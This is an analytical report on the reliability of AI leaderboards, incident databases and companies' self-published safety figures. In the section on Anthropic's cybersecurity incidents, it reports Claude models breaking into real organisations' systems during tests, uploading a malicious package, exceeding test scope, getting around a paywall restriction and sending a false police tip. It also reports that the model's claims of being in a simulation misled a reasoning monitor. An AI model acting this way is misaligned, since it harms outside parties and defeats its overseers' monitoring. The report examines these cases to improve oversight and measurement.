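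LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment did not show a gain on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues point to the 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a test can rank ordinary models well and still overrate one trained on similar prompts. The experiment makes it plausible that such training gives a model an advantage on Chatbot Arena, but it did not measure that advantage.

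Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, and it now also sells them analysis. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service that offers AI labs and other businesses evaluations based on visitors' feedback. By June 2026 the service's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to Constantin. This gives Arena a commercial reason to keep the companies it ranks happy, though it doesn't mean that customers can buy a better rank.

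### Retired models

Arena also removes models from its site. Singh and colleagues found that it had silently dropped 205, while its official list of retired models had 47. They claimed that this affected open models more, but the difference was modest. By their count, Arena had retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because visitors' questions change over time and the retired model is never tested on the new ones. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, one common in the first half of the simulation and the other in the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the early task but only 20% on the later one. When D was retired halfway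 through, B kept its early wins against D and avoided most of the later losses, so it ranked higher than it should have. Reweighting the votes can't correct this, because the missing comparisons were never made.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. Arena now keeps a public list of them, which makes it much easier to check which models have been retired, though it is harder to check why. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives examples of reasons, such as a newer model in the same series, but also lets Arena retire other models.

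### The current rules on private testing

Singh and colleagues most wanted Arena to stop letting companies test several unreleased variants, but its current policy still allows this, subject to capacity. Each variant runs under its own codename until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it, and Arena shares the result privately. Once a model is public, though, its maker can't halt a test or suppress the score.

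The main new safeguard is that if a company tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This policy is broader than LMArena's original promise, which covered only companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. But it is also vaguer, because LMArena had promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes and the policy gives no number. The policy also doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count once the label is removed.

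Arena has dealt more firmly with the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before launch must confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to these rules, though neither measures their effect. Hays and colleagues consider only public models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many variants a developer could have tested privately before a published lead stopped being evidence of a real difference. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed tests rather than votes. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to count as evidence even assuming no private testing. The top model's lead would still have counted if its maker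 had tried 13 variants, but not 27, and under more cautious assumptions the limit was eight.

Yang and Chen also point out that sibling models tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the best-scoring one benefits less from luck. In their scenarios, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where each variant faces different prompts and voters instead of the same fixed questions.

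### What Arena could publish

Arena runs the private tests itself, so it wouldn't have to rely on companies to report them honestly. When a model is released, Arena could print a line beside its score such as "best of 27 variants, 26 results withheld, 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 since". With that line and the confidence interval, a reader could quickly estimate how much of the score came from luck. Publishing the withheld scores, still under codenames, would also show how much the variants differed. Companies might object that this reveals unfinished products, but they would have little left to protect after the launch.

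A count of the variants tested would not be enough if companies used one round of results to design the next. Yang and Chen therefore recommend that leaderboards also record how a company fixed its set of candidates before it saw any scores. Arena could add the date of each test, so that readers could distinguish 27 variants tested together from nine rounds of three.

Disclosing how models are sampled would take less work. Arena could publish each model's share of comparisons by month, including the private variants, and the number of conversations each company received. At present it publishes only its sampling rule, which has become less specific. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still listed new and leading models as ones Arena might show more often. The current version mentions only "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

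The voters are the largest unknown. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes them as a large and changing public, and Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers and developers but gives no proportions. Arena may not know people's jobs, but it could report how many votes come from its most active 1% of visitors and how the mix of languages and topics, which affects the ranking, changes each month.

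Arena is already most open about its filters and style adjustments, thanks to its changelog. It publishes its scoring code and a sample of its data, including prompts, pairings and votes, which lets outsiders check the method but not reproduce the full leaderboard. They also can't see how many votes the filter for anomalous voters removes, or which models those votes involved. Arena could show the rankings with and without the style adjustment side by side, as LMSYS did in 2024, so that readers could see which models owed their place to bold text and long lists.

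## Public counts of AI incidents

The people who count AI harms work mostly from the news, so they miss whatever journalists miss. Nobody has a log of the harms that AI causes, whereas OpenRouter and Arena can log every request and every vote because they run the systems behind their rankings.

### How two databases collect cases

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report through a web form. A human editor then decides whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the report to the existing entry and the incident count stays the same.

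Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed a March 2025 copy of the database. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a few had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors.

The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a rise of 55%. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that the series probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media coverage.

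The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events", of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. One OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received. Another model then compares the event's summary with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor and decides whether to merge the events.

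The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026, up from about 13,664 in late February. That is an average of about 21 new entries a day, although some may be older cases added late. The monitor's method page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, or just over one a day.

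### What counts as one incident

Much of that gap comes from what each database accepts. Seven of 20 OECD entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026 were labelled hazards, including a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The other 13 were labelled incidents, including a survey about companies rehiring workers they had replaced with AI. The OECD could defend each label under its definitions, but few people who hear of 19,000 "incidents and hazards" will picture a job forecast or a survey. Stanford HAI's chart leaves out the hazards and shows a record 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

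Duplicates inflate the count. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. One of the November incidents was Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. The software classed the story as an incident because of the breach. If the monitor also recorded the breach when it first became public, it has counted the same harm twice. Harms that lead to lawsuits, inquiries and new laws have the most opportunities to be counted again.

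Composite entries have the opposite effect. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the same false answer poses a similar problem. The database's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, with the same cause and system and similar harm. They also accept entries for harm to society at large, which may have no identifiable victims to count.

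The count also depends on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many of the 109 new entries describe events from earlier years. Atherton, an editor of the database, had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for missing cases. The largest category, scams and consumer fraud using AI-generated or manipulated media, had 22 entries, nine of them from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. These searches made the database more complete, but the extra entries are not evidence that such fraud is growing. Several of the scams took place in 2023 and 2024, so adding them raised the totals for those years long after they had ended.

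### Exposure, harm and reporting

Even with perfect definitions and no duplicates, a count would mix together three quantities. For any one kind of harm,

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in a year, 4 in every million cause serious harm, and journalists report 5% of those harms. The next year, people have 200 million conversations, 3 in every million cause serious harm, and journalists, who are now more interested in the subject, report 10% of those harms.

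| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 4 | 3 | × 0.75 |
| Total harms | 400 | 600 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The count rises by 200% even though chatbots have become safer to use. Total harm, which matters to a regulator, rises by only 50%.

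Knowing the number of conversations would not be enough to correct this. Someone who divided incidents by conversations would get 0.2 per million in the first year and 0.3 in the second, and would conclude that the risk per conversation had risen by 50% when it had actually fallen by 25%.

The same arithmetic applies to the real increase from 233 incidents to 362, which is consistent with either a fall or a rise in harm per use. Assuming the reporting rate stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

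The reporting rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because unreported harms leave no public record. Comparing two databases helps a little. If one has 400 cases, another has 1,000, and 200 appear in both, then the second contains half of the first one's cases, which suggests a total of about 2,000. This works only if the databases miss cases independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the news, so both will miss harms that no journalist covered, and the estimate will probably be too low. The problem is probably worst for private harms. A company can estimate from its own logs how often users discuss self-harm, but a case may enter the public databases only when a family sues or talks to a reporter.

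Surveys don't rely on news reports. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents from China and would miss most harms to individuals, but it suggests that the growth in news-based counts isn't simply due to more organisations having trouble with AI.

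The OECD states on its monitor that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen "as a share of all AI news". This share adjusts for journalists' interest in AI, but not for how much people use it. A wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if no harm were prevented. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the same data more modestly, to track how coverage shifts among 14 themes such as child safety and cyberattacks.

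Exposure is often hard to define. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares several possible measures for health care. A hospital could count every output from an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit during which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital has five AI-related injuries in 1,000 visits, and those visits involved 4,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs. The rate is 5 per thousand visits, 1.25 per thousand decisions, or 0.025 per thousand outputs. A company that wanted to look safe could report only the rate per output. For deepfakes and hiring software, nobody collects exposure totals.

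### A comparison with California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks events on the road. McGregor, the database's founder, is one of the researchers.

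The first comparison of the two series was month by month. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for slow news coverage raised it only to 0.199 at best, with the news lagging by two months, and that result was not statistically significant.

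They then borrowed an idea from epidemiology, where health agencies with unreliable case counts still have to judge whether a disease is emerging, spreading or under control. The researchers defined six phases for AI harms, running from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a state where incidents are rare because safeguards work. They applied the same rules separately to the news-based series and the state's collisions. The results agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

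kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

This is a poor result for the database, but the test also has weaknesses. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules labeled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The state's series never received that label, so the two series could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. That is better than the kappa suggests, though still weak.

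The study also used only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and these seem to include Tesla crashes and cases outside California, which the state's test reports wouldn't cover. The database over-represents dramatic events, while the state's total counts a scraped bumper the same as a serious injury. A news-based count might track severe crashes better than it tracks all collisions, but the study didn't test this.

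Abraham and colleagues give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they base their percentages on 85 months. Anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know whether the dates or the number of months is wrong.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed almost flat while the number per million miles drifted down. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. But the downward trend has a p-value of 0.274, so if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least this strong about 27% of the time. And because the incidents come from the news, even a real decline in reported incidents per mile could mean that journalists had lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps, since dividing by mileage doesn't correct for changes in reporting.

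### The case for expert reading

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from the same entries than a statistical method can. To show this, they set aside the Tesla crashes, because a human was supervising the car, and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely let their cars become more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. From the articles, they then identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise, which a crash in June 2022 revealed, and Cruise's exit from the market after one of its cars reportedly dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

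The researchers say this reading recovered two of the most important shifts their statistical analysis had found. The match is approximate, since the nearest shifts in the state's collision data came six months earlier, in December 2021, and two months earlier, in August 2023.

The argument is plausible, because an article can show that a company has just entered a city, which a monthly total of two can't. But the evidence is thin. The readers were the researchers themselves, who already had the state's data, and anyone who follows the industry would remember Cruise's rise and fall without opening the database. The assumption that cars don't become more dangerous also rules out the possibility a safety regulator most needs to check. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment rather than in risk. A better test would give experts entries about a technology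 whose history they didn't know and whose official figures they hadn't seen.

Most kinds of harm have no official record to compare with. For deepfakes, the researchers estimated exposure from the GitHub stars of eight software projects, gradually giving older stars less weight. Stars are a weak proxy for the number of deepfakes made, and people can buy them. After adjusting for stars and Google searches, the researchers dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held when they changed several assumptions, but every version relied on stars.

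People can also treat expert judgments as more authoritative than the experts intended. In early 2026, a blog post on the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found it happening "on an industrial scale". They think the phases should structure expert judgment rather than replace it. A published phase would be more useful if the experts also listed their evidence and any disagreements.

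### When one company supplies most of the reports

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a meaningful total. In the United States, companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

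NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services. In April 2026 Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people had since reviewed all 1,098,047 of its reports and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. These made up nearly three-quarters of all reports for the year.

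Even the confirmed reports weren't about AI-generated images. They came from Amazon's scans of public web data for known abuse images, which it ran before using the data to train its models. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to the box on the form. A company might tick it because a user had generated an image or asked a chatbot for one, or because old photographs had turned up in training data. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the Internet", the New York Times gave a count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The misunderstanding lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation.

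Amazon had deliberately set its filter to flag too much, which is sensible when the aim is to keep abuse images out of a model. It scanned billions of items, and a filter that wrongly flags one item in a thousand produces a million false alarms per billion. Discarding some innocent pictures did the company little harm, but passing automatic matches to NCMEC without human review did real damage. The reports also included neither the file nor the digital fingerprint that had triggered the match, so NCMEC couldn't easily discover the problem.

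Without Amazon, the total is much smaller but still growing quickly. NCMEC lists about 330,000 reports from everyone else in 2025, including 182,000 about people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the box ticked, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to 330,000, roughly ninefold. Pfefferkorn wrote in January 2026, before NCMEC released these figures, that "there never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material. That is now hard to maintain, at least for reports. Some of the rise may come from better detection, and 133,000 of the 330,000 reports contained too little information to show what part AI had played.

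The same system also undercounted AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies submitting files had labelled just over 11,000 that way. A researcher who relied on the box instead of the companies' labels would have counted more than a million reports that had nothing to do with AI-generated files.

### What the people who count incidents should disclose

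A total needs to be published with its case definition, and with doubtful categories counted separately. The OECD already labels incidents and hazards separately, so it could publish a total for each instead of one combined total. NCMEC now sorts AI-related reports by type after receiving them. It told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its reporting system to allow more detail, though it noted that companies decide how much to provide.

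Readers should be able to see who had to report, and since when. NCMEC's reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law that required companies to report it. A note about the law on the chart would stop people from reading the whole increase as a rise in trafficking. For AI incidents in general, existing laws require reports of only the most serious cases. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that companies have a strong reason not to volunteer the rest, because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

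Only companies can report how much most AI systems are used, and they could do so by publishing the number of conversations or decisions each month. Until they do, a chart of incidents should carry a plain warning that it doesn't measure risk.

Publishers should give the number of reports from each major source and show the total with and without the largest. In NCMEC's case, the New York Times printed Amazon's share and readers still drew the wrong conclusion. They also needed to know what Amazon's reports were about and whether anyone had checked them. The AI Incident Database could label entries found through its editors' targeted searches. It could also measure the trend with a second series from a fixed list of news outlets, so that a search of the Balkan press would add to the full count without changing the trend.

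Each entry should have both the date of the event and the date it entered the database. For self-driving cars, the average delay in Abraham and colleagues' data was 170 days, although their fitted curve implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days. With both dates, a publisher can mark recent months as incomplete and compare yearly totals counted at the same point, such as four months after each year ended.

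The number of duplicates is easy to estimate by hand. The OECD could have people check a few hundred random entries each year and publish the share that repeat an earlier event or combine several. NCMEC already does something similar for files. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent it in 2025 were unique.

When a publisher changes how it counts incidents, it should show the old and new figures side by side, as with usage rankings. The OECD switched to language models for classifying incidents in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older cases the same way. Until that work is complete, any jump in the count around that date could be due to the change in software.

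## Safety figures that AI companies publish about their own systems

AI companies hold the logs of what their systems did, so they can find harms that never reach the news and publish a rate instead of just a count. But outsiders have to rely on the companies to search their logs well and report what they find.

### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.3 million people a week.

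The definition leaves out people who only hint at suicidal plans, because the signs must be "explicit", but it can count people who have no such plans, because the plans need only be "potential". OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That figure uses a broader definition and a different unit, so readers can't convert one into the other. They also can't work out a yearly figure, which could be anywhere from 0.15% of users, if the same people have these conversations every week, to 7.8% of a stable user base, if different people have them each week.

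OpenAI sorts conversations using "taxonomies", detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad answers. Outside clinicians reviewed them, but the statement doesn't include them. According to a footnote, the detection system has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, against recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, but gives no figure for precision or recall. It also doesn't make clear whether 0.15% is the share its system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors.

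The published validation mostly covers ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of them and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. On suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that the answers improved, but it can't show whether the software identified the right users.

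OpenAI also estimated that poor answers on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in real traffic, but it didn't give the rates before and after. A fall from 60% to 21% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions. OpenAI did give absolute scores for an automated test, in which the share of good answers rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. But it had picked the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

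Mengesha and colleagues encountered these gaps when they tried to use the figures. They complain that OpenAI gave some results only as relative changes or on a graph, and gave none for models before GPT-4o. They add that some users pick a model other than the default, and that some models get worse over long conversations.

OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial estimate that might "change materially" as its methods and users changed. It warned that later figures might not be comparable.

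### Why rare events are hard to measure

Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's weekly users have such conversations, and that the company's detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 998,500 people. The company would report a rate of about 0.23%, and over two-fifths of the flagged users would be false alarms.

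If half the conversations in a laboratory test were real cases, 99.9% of the same detector's flags would be correct, compared with 57% among ordinary users. Precision measured on a test set with so many real cases therefore doesn't show how precise the detector will be in ordinary use.

An outsider who knows the detector's error rates can undo the distortion. Let p be the true share of users, q the share flagged, s the recall and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of everyone else that the detector wrongly flags. Then

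q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.00235 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) is 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The formula is simple, but it needs a very exact value of f. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% were the raw share flagged, by a detector with 90% recall:

| False-positive rate | True share of users |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% |
| 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.15% | 0% |

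In the last row, every flag is a false alarm. Poor recall, by contrast, makes the published share too low. If the detector caught only half of the cases and made no false alarms, the true share would be 0.30%. OpenAI may have already corrected for these errors, but a reader can't tell.

A company can avoid measuring f directly by using precision, since p also equals q × precision / recall. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged cases chosen at random would get it to within about 3 percentage points. Recall is much harder, because somebody has to find the cases that the detector missed. In the example there are 150 of them among nearly a million unflagged users, or one in about 6,650, so reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged users at random would expect to find one or two. They could concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag,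 but they would then find few of the cases that scored far below it. Reading so many private conversations would also intrude on users' privacy.

Even if a detector's error rates stay constant, false positives can distort the trend in a published figure. Missed cases don't distort it, because if a detector always catches half of the real cases, the number it catches doubles when real cases double. But the number of false positives stays about the same however many real cases there are. If the true share in the example halved, the reported share would fall by only 29%, from 0.23% to 0.17%. If the company halved its false-positive rate instead, the figure would fall to 0.18% with no change in how users were feeling.

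### An estimate built on OpenAI's figures

Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor of the AI Incident Database, tried to distinguish an increase in danger from an increase in use. They considered conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
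|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

So the number of poor responses rose while the rate fell by almost half. (The paper gives the last factor as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the fraction upside down, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

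To get from OpenAI's figures to these, the researchers had to assume that:

- the 0.15% from October 2025 held in every week of 2024 and 2025
- it also held for every other chatbot, and for users of all ages
- each of these users had one relevant conversation a week
- about 18% of users were American, and each company's share of web traffic matched its share of users
- user numbers grew in a straight line between the months with data
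- all chatbots responded poorly as often as ChatGPT's default model seemed to in OpenAI's tests, which was 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The last assumption is the weakest because those tests were deliberately hard. The real number of poor responses is therefore probably well below the 2.4 million and 4 million in the table. The researchers' question also covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

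The fall in the rate doesn't depend on the 0.15% figure. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, the first two rows would double and the rate would stay the same. The fall comes from OpenAI's test scores, averaged over months in which the number of chatbot users was growing. The tripling of exposure is just the growth in estimated users. The part of the result about safety is mostly OpenAI's own test results in another form, though a reader might take it for an outside check on the company.

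The researchers acknowledge uncertainty in their conclusion that use is growing while harm per use is falling, giving it a weight of 58.6%. They put 31.6% on the trend being unclassifiable and 9.8% on both growing. These weights rest on a rough judgment that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A factor of two seems too small for the yearly totals, given how hard the tests were, though an error that affected both years equally wouldn't change the trend.

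They also looked for a minimum number of harms in the news-based databases. A language model that read the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries and put the number of harms between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, one about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other about OpenAI's own statement on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

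OpenAI had estimated how many users were in distress, not how many ChatGPT had harmed, but publishing the estimate still raised the count of harms. Google had released no such figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026, so it added nothing to the count. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composites and duplicates.

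### How Anthropic's incident count changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several counts of a different kind of harm in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents involving six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed.

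In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed. If Anthropic hadn't searched for these incidents, they might never have been counted.

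The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then ran a much larger search. In September it reported that it had scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and that Claude had reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

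| | Transcripts searched | Incidents | Runs involved | Runs per transcript searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 3 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| September | about 481 million | 4 | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The wider search included many records from work unrelated to hacking, where such an incident was never likely, so the nearly 3,000-fold lower rate in the last column doesn't show that Claude became safer. Even the 141,006 runs are only those in which, as far as Anthropic knew in July, Claude could have reached the internet. A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which Claude had both a hacking task and a working internet connection.

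The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The company also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

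The count also depends on which cases qualify. Anthropic's four incidents exclude one that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Including this incident would raise the total from four incidents to five, or from seven runs to 16. Anthropic disclosed the exclusion, but anyone who repeats "four incidents" without mentioning it will mislead people. The nine-in-43 figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

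Severity is another threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. It grouped the cases identified "to date" into four categories. Each category could contain any number of cases, so adding the four categories to the four incidents would not give the total number of cases.

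Anthropic also changed its classification of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model itself behaves. By September, after closer study, it had concluded that Claude's behaviour was misaligned and that Anthropic had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. This change would have added three to a count of alignment failures, although no new incidents had occurred.

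Incidents can also go undiscovered for months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". The January incident took about seven months to find. Any count of Claude's incidents in the summer of 2026 would have been too low if Anthropic had published it that summer, and a count published now may still be too low.

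Outside databases also choose how to count incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a 1 September entry in the OECD's monitor, covers the breaches at all three organisations, so Anthropic's three incidents and six runs appear there as one entry.

### What companies should publish with a rate or a count

When a company publishes a rate, it would help readers most to add the detector's precision and recall in real traffic, along with the number of conversations that reviewers read to estimate them. The company should also state whether it has already corrected the published figure. In the example above, it could write: "We flagged 0.23% of weekly users. Reviewers confirmed 57% of a random 1,000 flags, and we estimate that we catch 90% of cases, so our best estimate is 0.15%." A reader could then recalculate the rate with a lower estimate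 of recall.

Readers also need the definition of what is being counted, examples of conversations that fall just inside and just outside that definition, and the number of users or conversations behind the percentage. If a company announces that poor answers have fallen by 65%, it should give the rates before and after. When it changes its detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results.

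A company that publishes a count of incidents involving its own systems should say which records it left out, which it searched, and in how many of those the event could have happened. It should give the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, along with its severity threshold and the number of cases that fell below it. For each case, it should give the dates when the event happened, when the company found it, when it told the people affected, and when it told the public.

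Anthropic has already published much of this for its cybersecurity incidents, including the size of each search and the runs behind each incident, and it has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when. It could also publish an estimate of how much its searches miss. For example, it could hide a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the real transcripts and report how many the search finds. If the search found 270 out of 300, readers would know that it misses about one in ten of the kinds of incident the company thought to invent.

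## The human feedback behind reward models

Developers rarely publish preference data, so the data get much less public attention than rankings or incident counts. But these data are used to train reward models, whose scores influence what a chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people.

### From prompts to a trained chatbot

Developers first need prompts. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took most of them from customers who were trying out its models. It removed duplicates, limited how many came from any one customer, and dropped those with personal information. Anthropic and Meta instead asked the people who judged the answers to write their own prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documents, describes these methods.

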